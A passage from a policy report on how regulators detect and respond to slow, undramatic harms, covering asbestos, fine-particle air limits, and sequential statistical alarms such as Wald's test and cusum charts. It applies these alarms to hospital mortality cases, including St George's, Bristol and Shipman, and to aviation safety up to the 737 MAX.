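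Real organisations can easily make the same error, because each lucky escape looks like another test the system has passed. Pieces of insulating foam had struck NASA's space shuttles on many flights that landed safely before one fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. An analyst who recorded those flights only as successes would have lowered the estimated risk after each one, but if the analyst had recorded the foam strikes as precursors to an accident, they would have had a growing count of dangerous events and a reason to find out what a larger piece could do.

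## What happens to harms that never produce a disaster?

Some hazards kill people one at a time, often decades after exposure, and never produce a disaster to investigate. Governments let asbestos keep killing people for decades after statistics had shown the danger. The United States tightened its limits on fine particles in the air without a disaster, but slowly and with repeated help from the courts. Dramatic events probably explain only a small part of this neglect.

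### Comparing the cost of a year of life

If governments neglect harms that never produce a disaster, there should be cheap ways of saving lives that are not fully used. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to controls on factory emissions. For each measure, they divided the net cost by the years of life saved. The median was $42,000 per life-year, but some measures saved more money than they cost and others cost over $10 billion per life-year. The median cost per life-year was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. Graham and Vaupel (1981) had found similarly wide gaps among 57 programmes.

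Tammy Tengs and John Graham then estimated how many lives are lost because of this unevenness. They had national figures for 185 of the measures, which together cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years, according to Tengs's summary for the free-market think tank NCPA. They ranked the measures by cost per life-year and calculated what the same money would achieve if it went to the cheapest ones first. It would save about 1.23 million life-years, which they translated into roughly 60,000 more lives a year. For example, screening black newborns for sickle-cell disease cost $236 per life-year, yet a fifth of them went unscreened, while a rule on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants was fully in force at $5.4 million per life-year.

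Graham called the result "statistical murder", and opponents of regulation often cited it. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) objects that many of the measures never took effect. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented only 11 of these. Tengs said that the study treated just 20 of the 185 as wholly unimplemented. The study must therefore have treated firms as paying for at least 59 environmental rules that the EPA never put into force. Some measures also appeared more than once, and the phosphorus plants were listed five times.

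Heinzerling also criticises the study for leaving non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems out of its benefits, and for reducing future benefits by 5 per cent for each year of delay. At that rate, preventing a death from cancer 40 years from now counts for about a seventh of preventing a death today. Economists commonly discount this way, but it makes slow hazards look less important, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen.

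The missing rules damage the study's political use more than its total. All 139 government regulations in the data accounted for $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion. Under the ideal plan, the last dollars would go to measures costing up to $600,000 per life-year, so a smaller budget would cut those first. Even if the last $4.11 billion bought a life-year for every $100,000, losing it all would remove only about 41,000 of the 1.23 million life-years. Over half of the potential gain came from medicine, and less than 2 per cent came from moving money around within the EPA, as Heinzerling herself points out.

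A bigger weakness of the total is that it covers only measures with a published analysis and relies on experts' estimates of how widely people used them. The figure of 60,000 is reasonable evidence that large gains were available, but it is too rough to use as a count of deaths.

The results also complicate the idea that governments neglect some harms because they are undramatic. Toxic substances do scattered, delayed damage that never produces a disaster, and controlling them was by far the most expensive way to save a life-year. The cheap, underused measures included ordinary medical care, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking. Tengs and Graham did not sort hazards by how dramatic they were, so their study cannot show whether the money went to the dramatic ones.

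### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is a much clearer case of neglect. David Gee and Morris Greenberg tell its history in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001). In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory. Britain's Factory Department considered the matter in 1911 and 1917 and decided the evidence did not justify further action. By 1918 some North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

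Proper statistics arrived in 1930, when Edward Merewether, a government doctor, reported on his examinations of British asbestos workers. He found scarring of the lungs in about two-thirds of those with 20 or more years in the job, and in none of those with less than four. The government issued dust regulations the following year, so in this case statistics did lead quickly to a tighter limit. But the rules covered only factories that made asbestos products, not the builders and shipyard workers who used them. Officials brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

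In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported 11 deaths from lung cancer among long-serving men at a factory in Rochdale, where fewer than one would have been expected at ordinary death rates. Five years later, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs. Some of their patients had lived near the mines but never worked with asbestos. But Britain waited until 1985 to ban blue and brown asbestos and until 1999 to ban white, the most common kind. The European Union agreed a general ban in 1999, which took full effect in 2005.

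Much of the delay in acting came from latency, the gap between exposure and illness. Suppose 1,000 people a year start a job that will kill one in ten of them 30 years later. By the time the first of them dies, 30,000 people have started the job, and 3,000 will die of it even if all work stops that day. Most of the delay in detecting the harm therefore comes from the disease itself, however good the statistics are. In Britain, mesothelioma deaths rose from 153 in 1968 to about 2,500 a year in the 2010s, long after the country had stopped importing much asbestos.

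The victims were also scattered. A plumber who had worked for a dozen employers might die in retirement, under the care of a doctor who never asked about his jobs. Causation was easy to dispute because smoking causes most lung cancer and many asbestos workers smoked. The company that owned the Rochdale factory also tried to stop Doll from publishing, and Canada, a major exporter, challenged France's asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization but lost in 2001.

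Cost was a more defensible reason for delay. Asbestos was cheap and fireproof, and substitutes for some uses were poor. By Tengs's figures, banning it in vehicle brake blocks cost about $29,000 per life-year saved, which is low, but banning it in automatic transmissions cost more than $66 million per life-year and would have saved about one life-year every 3,000 years.

The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned the bans in 1991, partly because it disagreed with how the agency weighed costs and benefits. Heinzerling notes that the agency banned no substances under the same provision in the following decade. The EPA banned white asbestos, the only kind still imported, in 2024.

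A total ban on asbestos in 1931 would have been hard to defend given what people knew then, because controlling the dust looked like a reasonable remedy. By the mid-1960s, it no longer did. The European Environment Agency's report cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965, rather than 1993, would have spared about 34,000 victims.

Television helped Britain move faster on asbestos in the 1980s. A 1982 documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos factory for a few months as a teenager. The government soon announced stricter exposure limits, 27 years after Doll's figures were published.

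### How fine particles got a limit

The evidence of harm from fine particles, those smaller than 2.5 micrometres across, was purely statistical. In the Six Cities study, published in 1993, Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years, during which 1,430 died. After adjusting for smoking, weight, education and exposure at work, they found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8 to 47 per cent.

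The Six Cities study covered few places, and something other than pollution might have caused the extra deaths in the dirtier ones. In 1995, a study of about 295,000 adults in 50 urban areas found that the risk of death was 17 per cent higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted. Industry groups complained that outsiders could not check the data. An independent team then reanalysed both studies and reported in 2000 that the main results held up.

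Nobody could have noticed these deaths without such studies. The EPA estimated that its latest tightening of the limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths a year, a figure that health and environmental groups repeat in *Coalition Sues Trump EPA for Failure to Implement Life-Saving National Soot Standard* (2026). About three million Americans die each year, so that is at most about one death in 670. The difference in deaths between a mild flu season and a bad one is several times larger.

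The agency's five-year reviews give it a reason to look for harms even when there has been no disaster. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) explains that each review must be "thorough" and cover both the science and the limit. An independent committee of experts makes its own recommendations, and the agency must explain any important departure from them. The standard must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, whatever it costs to meet.

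An agency with such a duty can't keep an outdated limit by doing nothing. It must announce and justify its decision to keep the limit, and defend that decision in court. Anyone can also sue if the agency misses the deadline.

*Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had reviewed only one of its six standards by the first deadline, at the end of 1980. The agency finished reviewing two others four years late and had still not finished the remaining three. It has missed every deadline for reviewing its standard on particles.

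| Year the EPA completed its review of particle limits | Years since the previous decision | Annual limit on fine particles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 16 | none |
| 1997 | 10 | 15 µg/m³ |
| 2006 | 9 | 15 µg/m³ |
| 2013 | 6 | 12 µg/m³ |
| 2020 | 8 | 12 µg/m³ |

The first fine-particle limit, set in 1997, resulted from a lawsuit by the American Lung Association. In *American Lung Association v. Browner* (1994), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona found that the EPA had gone almost 12 years without reviewing the science on particles and had in effect "nullified" the requirement to do so every five years. The EPA asked for until December 1998, arguing that a hurried review would be easier to attack in court, but the judge ordered a faster one. The Six Cities study had appeared less than a year before his ruling, so the lawsuit forced a decision soon after strong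 new evidence became available.

A deadline forces an agency to decide, but it doesn't determine what the agency decides. In 2018 the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, ordered staff to speed up a particle review then due to end in 2022, according to E&E News' *Pruitt outlines plan to overhaul Clean Air Act reviews*. Critics suspected that he mainly wanted to finish before President Trump's term ended. The expert committee split over whether the evidence justified a stricter limit, and in December 2020 the agency kept it at 12.

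The Biden administration reopened the question within months. It replaced the committee's members and added newer studies to the scientific assessment. The new members all agreed that 12 was too high. Most recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and the rest recommended one between 10 and 11. In 2024 the agency chose 9. The revision was early and optional, so the five-year deadline did not directly cause it. The science, the committee and the government had all changed in under four years, so it is hard to say how much of the tightening was due to the science.

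The limit of 9 is still in force, but its future is uncertain. In November 2025 the EPA, again under President Trump, asked the court to strike down its own rule. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the request as a way to avoid the public process that repealing a rule normally requires. The judges unanimously refused in June 2026. They held that an early revision may focus on the most relevant new science, because a full review each time would stop the agency from responding promptly.

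In August, industry groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*), as did 25 states. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* argues on the states' behalf that as a limit falls, the evidence of harm gets weaker and the cost of meeting it rises, so the agency should take more care. That is a fair point about policy, and a rule that ignores cost could well end up too strict. But ignoring cost has also protected the limit from the objection that helped defeat the asbestos bans.

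A stricter limit doesn't reduce pollution until officials apply it. The EPA should have decided by February 2026 which areas violate the new limit, and states with such areas must then plan how to comply. The EPA missed that deadline too, and in July another court gave it until 6 February 2027. In October the agency asked for comments on its approach but said it did not think anyone should implement the standard (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). The Supreme Court petitions were still pending in mid-November.

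This process was slow, but it coincided with much cleaner air. Average concentrations of fine particles fell by 43 per cent in the first two decades of the century, though cleaner engines, the acid rain programme and the switch from coal to gas account for part of the fall. Disasters also contributed, because the deadly smogs of Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948 and London in 1952 had prompted much of the early research and law on air pollution. The fine-particle limit was built on that law, but no new smog prompted it.

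### Do disasters crowd out quieter harms?

Disasters can pull attention and staff away from other problems. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the Olympics reduced American relief for unrelated disasters, which is good evidence that attention is limited, at least for decisions an official can make in a day. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI moved many agents to counter-terrorism and investigated far fewer ordinary crimes, including fraud.

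Tuberculosis is the clearest example from health. The World Health Organization reported that new diagnoses fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020, as clinics and laboratories shifted to Covid-19, and that tuberculosis deaths rose for the first time in more than a decade. Lockdowns also kept patients at home, so diverted resources caused only some of that harm.

In all these examples, a large event disrupted something within days or months. But the neglect of asbestos lasted most of a century, in many countries that had different disasters at different times. The EPA missed its particle deadline in all five reviews. If disasters were the main cause of the delays, it would probably have met the deadline in at least some of the quieter periods. Five is too few for a proper test, but the delays fit better with an agency that is always short of time and faces lawsuits whatever it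 decides.

Disasters probably lengthen delays in addressing less visible harms by drawing regulators' attention away from them, but these delays mostly have other causes, such as latency and organised opposition. A response to a disaster can also cause less visible harm directly, as when coal plants replaced reactors that Germany closed after Fukushima. That direct harm is easier to demonstrate than an effect on regulators' attention.

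### What a limit based on counts requires

Fine particles suited the statistical approach unusually well because public monitors measured exposure and the doctors who filled in the death certificates had no stake in the result. People still argue over the measurements. Jones reports that a common type of monitor may read too high, which could decide whether a county close to 9 µg/m³ passes.

Employers controlled much of the information about who had breathed asbestos dust and who had fallen ill, and they had incentives to withhold it. Other harms have no reliable exposure figure. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, for example, so a rise in complaints could mean more abuse or just more reporting.

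Counting also requires harm that has already happened. The Harvard researchers could publish their result only because 1,430 of the people they followed had died. Waiting for such data is tolerable when each year of delay adds a small and fairly steady number of deaths. It is much harder to accept when an illness takes 30 years to appear, or when the first event could kill thousands. In those cases, a regulator has to act on laboratory tests, precursors or knowledge of the mechanism before there is any harm to count.

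## How can accumulating counts be turned into an alarm?

A running count of deaths can serve as an alarm if someone decides beforehand what death rate is acceptable, what higher rate the alarm should detect, and how many false alarms are tolerable. Statisticians developed good methods for this in the 1940s and 1950s, and some of the best-documented examples come from hospitals. In 2000 St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants amid concern that more patients were dying than before. Newspapers reported that 80 per cent of the last ten patients had died, more than five times the national average. A standard alarm applied to the hospital's whole record would have gone off in 1990.

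### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

Suppose a hospital accepts that 15 per cent of its heart transplant patients will die within 30 days. Using an ordinary significance test, it would raise an alarm if it saw so many deaths that, at a true rate of 15 per cent, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing at least that many. The chance of a false alarm is then 5 per cent, but only if the hospital runs the test once.

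If a hospital repeats the test after every operation, it is certain to get a false alarm eventually. The first 100 operations make up only 1 per cent of the first 10,000, so the test after 10,000 is nearly independent of the test after 100 and has almost a fresh 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The same is true after a million operations, and after 100 million. The tests in between add further chances, so false alarms also come early. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, examined the St George's programme and put the chance of a false alarm at 17 per cent if a hospital repeated such a test through 371 operations.

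Researchers often do something similar when they check their results as they go and stop once the results look significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

### Wald's sequential test

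The sequential probability ratio test allows for constant checking. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed it for choosing between two possible rates, here an acceptable death rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that the hospital wants to catch. After each operation, the analyst updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at p₁ divided by their probability at p₀. It is easier to work with logarithms, because each patient then adds a fixed score to a running total:

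score for a death = ln(p₁ ÷ p₀)

score for a survival = ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)).

If p₀ is 15 per cent and p₁ is 20 per cent, each death adds 0.288 to the total and each survival subtracts 0.061. The total tends to rise if more than about 17 per cent of patients die, and to fall if fewer do.

The hospital chooses α, the chance of an alarm when the true rate is p₀, and β, the chance of missing a true rate of p₁. These determine where to put the alarm line. Let A be the likelihood ratio at the line. Any series of results that reaches the line is at least A times as probable at p₁ as at p₀. The total reaches the line with probability 1 − β at p₁ and α at p₀, so 1 − β must be at least A × α. Wald therefore puts the line at

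ln((1 − β) ÷ α).

With α at 5 per cent and β at 20 per cent, this is ln(16), or 2.77. By the same reasoning, the hospital can accept the lower rate and stop if the total falls to ln(β ÷ (1 − α)), or −1.56.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. An ordinary test needs about 340 operations to tell 15 per cent from 20 per cent with these error rates. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs about 210 on average if the true rate is 20 per cent and about 160 if it is 15 per cent.

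Modern "anytime-valid" tests drop the lower line, so that monitoring can continue for as long as anyone likes. Ramdas and colleagues explain them as bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on deaths at odds that are fair if the true rate is 15 per cent. Each death multiplies her money by 1.33 and each survival multiplies it by 0.94, so her money always equals the likelihood ratio. In a fair game her expected wealth can't rise above £1, whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop. If she plans to stop on reaching £20, her chance of ever getting there is therefore at most one in 20. This result is called Ville's inequality:

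P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1 ÷ c.

An alarm set to go off at £20, or a total score of 3.0, has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off falsely, however often the hospital checks. But this guarantee may make the test slower to detect a real problem.

### Eight deaths in ten operations

The newspaper figure for St George's makes a useful test case. Against an alternative of 20 per cent, eight deaths and two survivals score

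8 × 0.288 − 2 × 0.061 = 2.18,

which is below the alarm line of 2.77. Against an alternative of 30 per cent, each death adds 0.693 and each survival subtracts 0.194, so the same ten operations score 5.16 and easily cross the line. An alternative of 22 per cent would have been just enough.

The test against 20 per cent raises no alarm because a death is only a third more likely at 20 per cent than at 15, so each death is weak evidence of which rate is correct. Ten operations could trigger an alarm only if all ten patients died, even though the probability of eight or more deaths in ten is about one in 115,000 at a true rate of 15 per cent. A test designed to find a small, lasting increase is poor at detecting a sudden, large one, so a hospital that worries about both should run two tests and allow for the extra false alarms.

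Analysts must choose those tests before they see the results. Somebody who has already seen eight deaths in ten operations can pick an alternative death rate of 30 per cent and get an alarm. Choosing to look at ten operations raises the same problem, because people might have been just as worried about five deaths in a row, 12 in the last 20 operations, or a cluster in another department. To calculate the chance of a false alarm, an analyst would need a list of every pattern that would have caused concern, and nobody can write that list afterwards. Poloniecki and colleagues conclude that no method can give the false-alarm rate once people have chosen the test based on the results.

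Even the count of eight depended on such choices. Poloniecki and colleagues found that five of the last ten patients had died within 30 days. They suggest that the newspapers' figure used a different survival period or ordered the cases differently. Five deaths in ten score 1.14 against an alternative death rate of 20 per cent and 2.50 against 30 per cent, both below the alarm line.

The programme once had eight deaths in ten operations, but that run ended with operation 230, in 1994. If the true death rate were 15 per cent, the chance of such a run somewhere in the series would be about one in 500.

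### What the whole record showed

Surgeons at St George's carried out 371 heart transplants between 1986 and 2000, and 79 of the patients (21 per cent) died within 30 days. Wald's test, comparing a death rate of 15 per cent with one of 20 per cent, crosses the alarm line at operation 56, which was in 1990, judging by the yearly totals. Crossing the line at that point takes 18 deaths. If the analyst keeps adding each operation's score until the end of the series, the total reaches 5.0.

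Poloniecki and colleagues applied seven tests. All of them gave a signal at some point, but they gave conflicting results about the programme's condition at the end.

| Test | First signal, at operation | Signal at the end | Chance of a false alarm over the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average death rate differs from 15% | 16 | yes | 17% |
| Average death rate is above 20% | 19 | no | 28% |
| Eight deaths in any ten operations | 230 | no | 0.2% |
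| Five deaths in a row | 230 | no | 2.3% |
| Wald's test, 15% against 20% | 56 | yes | 5% |
| Cumulative sum chart | 57 | yes | 11% |
| Chart of changes from the hospital's own earlier results | 104 (an improvement) | no | 25% |

These results can be reconciled. The long-run death rate was clearly above 15 per cent but not clearly above 20 per cent, and the last few operations went badly, but not badly enough to trigger the tests for clusters. The yearly death rate was uneven, at 50 per cent in 1988, 8 per cent in 1991, 27 per cent in 1994, 4 per cent in 1998 and 50 per cent in 2000, when there were only eight operations. The newspaper story implied a simpler history, in which good results had recently turned bad.

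The choice of alternative also affects the result for the whole record. The 371 operations score −1.9 against 30 per cent, the alternative that makes eight deaths in ten look so alarming, and this score favours a true rate of 15 per cent. The observed rate of 21 per cent lies between the two hypotheses but fits the lower one slightly better. A hospital that tested only for a doubling of its death rate could therefore miss a smaller increase for many years.

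An alarm in 1990 would have been a reason to investigate, but not proof of poor care. Poloniecki and colleagues had trouble finding a national average death rate and used 15 per cent as a substitute. That was lenient for the late 1990s, when other British centres averaged about 11 per cent, but it may have been too strict for the 1980s, when heart transplants were newer. The patients might also have been unusually ill. Records of their risk factors exist only from 1995. For the 132 operations those records cover, the risk factors predicted about 12 deaths, but 24 occurred.

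### Cumulative sum charts

Wald's test is designed for a rate that stays the same, but a hospital usually wants to know whether its death rate has changed. Suppose only ten of a surgeon's first 100 patients die. Without a lower stopping line, the total falls to −2.6. If the surgeon's results then get worse, the total must climb 5.4 points to reach the alarm line, rather than 2.8 points from zero, so the earlier good results delay the alarm.

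In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed a simple remedy called the cumulative sum chart, or cusum. It uses the same scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score for the latest patient).

Earlier good results therefore can't build up to offset later bad ones, and the chart can respond to a deterioration whenever it begins. The disadvantage of a cusum is that if the hospital keeps using it, the total will eventually cross any line by chance and set off a false alarm.

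Statisticians therefore usually describe a cusum by its average run length, the average number of cases before it gives an alarm. For the chart at St George's, Poloniecki and colleagues calculated an average of 3,662 operations between false alarms if the true rate stayed at 15 per cent. They also give an average of 29 operations to an alarm if the rate rose to 20 per cent, but that can't be right, because the chart needs at least 12 deaths to reach its alarm line, and 12 deaths take 60 operations on average at that rate. A standard approximation gives about 270 operations. St George's carried out about 27 heart transplants a year, so it would have taken ten years to notice the increase, with 13 or 14 extra deaths in that time. Detecting a rise to 30 per cent would have taken about 70 operations, or less than three years.

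The hospital could lower the line to shorten the delay, at the price of more false alarms. But the exchange is not one for one. Raising the line by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, roughly doubles the time between false alarms, while the added delay is only

0.69 ÷ average score per case after the rate has risen.

That comes to about 77 more operations on a chart designed to detect a rise from 15 to 20 per cent, and about ten more on one designed to detect a rise to 30 per cent. Avoiding false alarms therefore adds many more operations when the hospital is looking for a small increase than when it is looking for a large one.

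A cusum would also detect the faulty heater valve discussed at the start of the report sooner than the yearly count does. With the same false-alarm rate as the threshold of 20 deaths a year, it would take roughly four years instead of eight, which halves the extra deaths to about 20. It is faster because it adds up several moderately bad years, none of which reaches 20 deaths.

False alarms can come sooner than an average run length suggests. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, point out that more than half of a cusum's false alarms occur before the average, because a few very long runs pull the average up. At an average of 3,662 operations, about half would come within the first 2,500. In principle, a rule could have a long average run length and still give many false alarms in its first weeks.

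*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) describes a class of alarms with a stronger guarantee. If the designer sets the average run length to at least b cases, the chance of a false alarm in the first t cases is at most t ÷ b. With b at 3,000 operations, for example, the chance in the first 300 is at most 10 per cent. The guarantee can also be based on exposure instead of calendar time, so a busy hospital uses up its allowance of false alarms faster than a quiet one.

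### Bristol and Harold Shipman

A hospital that accepts sicker patients will have more deaths, so most medical charts adjust the scores for each patient's risk. Gombay and colleagues describe a version that detects a rise in the odds of death. If the chart is set to detect a doubling, a death adds 0.64 to the score when the patient's predicted risk was 5 per cent, but only 0.36 when it was 40 per cent. If the high-risk patient survives, the score falls by 0.34, about seven times as much as when the low-risk patient survives.

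*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's test in this form to two British scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The test could have raised an alarm once the national register of heart surgery for 1991 was published. Surgeons there kept operating until 1995, and a public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than at a typical unit. As a check, Spiegelhalter and colleagues also tested a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant departure from the expected death rate.

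Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered his patients with injections of diamorphine. Police arrested him in 1998, and a public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that an alarm could have come in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on which records and which comparison death rate the analyst used. An alarm in 1985 would have come after about 64 of the deaths, but it might have saved nearly 200 people.

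The early date assumes access to death rates for individual family doctors, which had never been available (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*). The most revealing comparison was between the death certificates Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or in his surgery and those signed by other local doctors. Richard Baker, a professor who made this comparison for the government in 2001, found 224 more deaths than expected among people aged 65 and over. The inquiry later confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in that age group, so the statistics were accurate once somebody had collected the right data.

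Just after Shipman's conviction, Frankel, Sterne and Davey Smith (2000), in *Mortality variations as a measure of general practitioner performance*, argued that monitoring deaths would have done little good. They considered a test that flags any practice whose death rate in a single year is significantly above the national rate. In a practice with 3,600 patients, like Shipman's, the test could miss 18 extra deaths a year. It would also flag about 45 of England's 9,000 practices for investigation each year by chance alone.

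The figures from Frankel and colleagues are a good argument against yearly tests but a weaker one against cumulative tests. According to Thomas in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, about ten more of Shipman's patients died each year than expected in the early 1990s. If a practice expects 40 deaths in a year, chance alone will produce 50 or more about one year in 14. Over four years the practice expects 160 deaths, and chance alone will produce 200 or more in only about one such period in 800. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that repeated high figures below the threshold could receive extra attention, which a cusum gives automatically.

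### What the other alarms turned out to be

The Shipman inquiry commissioned researchers at Imperial College London to test cusum charts, and Paul Aylin and colleagues reported the results in *Following Shipman* (2003). They used the annual deaths of patients registered with 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999. They set the alarm line to catch 97 per cent of doctors whose death rates were two standard deviations too high, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Thirty-three doctors crossed the line, including Shipman, though he was not the most extreme.

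At a stricter setting, designed to detect an increase of four standard deviations, Shipman and 11 others crossed the alarm threshold. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) reports on the five of those 11 who worked in West Sussex. After adjustment for age and sex, their patients died at 1.5 to 2.4 times the local rate. Two experienced doctors independently read the notes of 153 patients for whom the five had signed death certificates, and found no evidence of poor care.

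The five doctors' death rates were probably high because many of their patients lived in nursing homes. Over a third of their patients' deaths took place in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth of deaths nationally, and the doctors with the largest share of nursing-home deaths had the highest death rates. Investigations of other doctors on the list reached the same conclusion. The charts had correctly detected high death rates, but the cause was the mix of patients. A higher alarm line would not have solved this problem, because the extra deaths were real and would have kept accumulating. Solving it required better data on who lived in nursing homes.

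The investigation did not rule out every concern. In 39 of the 153 cases, neither reviewer was sure they would have signed the certificate, mainly because the notes contained too little information. Billett and colleagues also warn that "nursing homes" is an incomplete explanation unless someone knows how many deaths to expect in a well-run home.

Checking even five doctors was slow and expensive. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors at the time. If the stricter setting had flagged the same proportion of them, about 320 would have needed an investigation, and those investigations might have found one murderer or none. Since 2004, British patients have also registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor, which makes it harder to distinguish extra deaths among one doctor's patients from deaths among the patients of several colleagues.

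### Alarms in routine use

England has run a national system of hospital cusum charts since 2007. The system monitors deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital organisations, and researchers at Imperial College write to a hospital when one of its charts crosses the alarm threshold. They set each threshold so that the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 per cent a year, but with about 16,500 charts, that still produces 16 or 17 false alarms a year. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* that chance alone may explain up to 19 per cent of the alerts between 2011 and 2013.

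Soon after it began, the system helped to prompt the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries later found severe failings in emergency care. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 alerts that the national regulator followed up. In 69 per cent of these cases, hospitals found care that they could improve, and in 25 per cent they found failings that might have affected patients' outcomes. The second figure is more informative, because a careful reader might find something to improve in the notes of almost any two dozen patients. Without a similar review of hospitals that had no alert, it is hard to say how well the charts pick out bad care.

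The sharp fall in death rates after an alert is weak evidence that the letters saved lives. The patient group concerned averaged 3.8 deaths a month in the three months before an alert and 2.5 in the three months after, even though the letters usually took about three months to arrive. Much of the fall was probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results, which are partly due to bad luck, to be followed by more ordinary ones. The same thing would happen after a government tightened a safety limit in response to a bad run, and it could make a useless measure look effective.

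Automatic charts can still save time. Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, ran Wald's test on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The test flagged all five cases in which the state had judged a hospital's annual death rate too high, and one other. In the first of the five, the state published its judgment between two and nearly three years after collecting the data. The comparison is better evidence of the test's speed than of its accuracy, because the state also based its judgments on a statistical analysis of the same operations.

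Spiegelhalter and Best recommend screening with such charts, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages. A hospital can then set a different line for each response. Reading two dozen sets of notes is much less disruptive than suspending heart transplants, so the line for a review can be lower. If the line for a suspension is 2.3 points higher on the same cusum, false suspensions will be roughly ten times rarer than false reviews.

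## How do safety regulators keep one accident from setting the rule?

Regulators have tried giving accident investigations to a separate body, tying fixed responses to measured thresholds, and requiring new rules to pass a cost test. These practices have often kept the response to an accident proportionate. They help much less when a regulator's risk calculation relies on a bad assumption, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

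### Investigators who cannot write rules

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board works out why an airliner crashed and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can make them compulsory. The FAA must reply to each recommendation within 90 days and may refuse it. The board therefore has no rules of its own to defend, and it can say what would have prevented a crash without deciding whether the remedy is worth its cost. The FAA decides that later, often after public attention has faded.

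In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, and killed 230 people. Many people at first suspected a bomb or a missile, and rules against those would have left the tanks as they were. Senator Grassley wrote in a letter to the FAA that the agency passed 40 new regulations after the accident, many based on the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations. But the FAA took until 2008 to require systems that make the vapour in fuel tanks less likely to ignite, partly because of a long argument over cost.

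*Policy Shock* recommends standing expert bodies of this kind as a way for governments to learn from crises. Their contribution to aviation safety is hard to measure because engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades. They are also slow. Indonesia's investigators took a year to publish their final report on the first 737 MAX crash, while the FAA had to decide within weeks whether the aircraft should keep flying.

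### The forecast before the second 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond when the tail moves by itself and pushes the nose down. By then it had also decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software.

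The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, reports that in early December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged, even with the directive in force. The agency forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths across the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about one crash every two years. A review board in Seattle considered the forecast on 11 December. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people.

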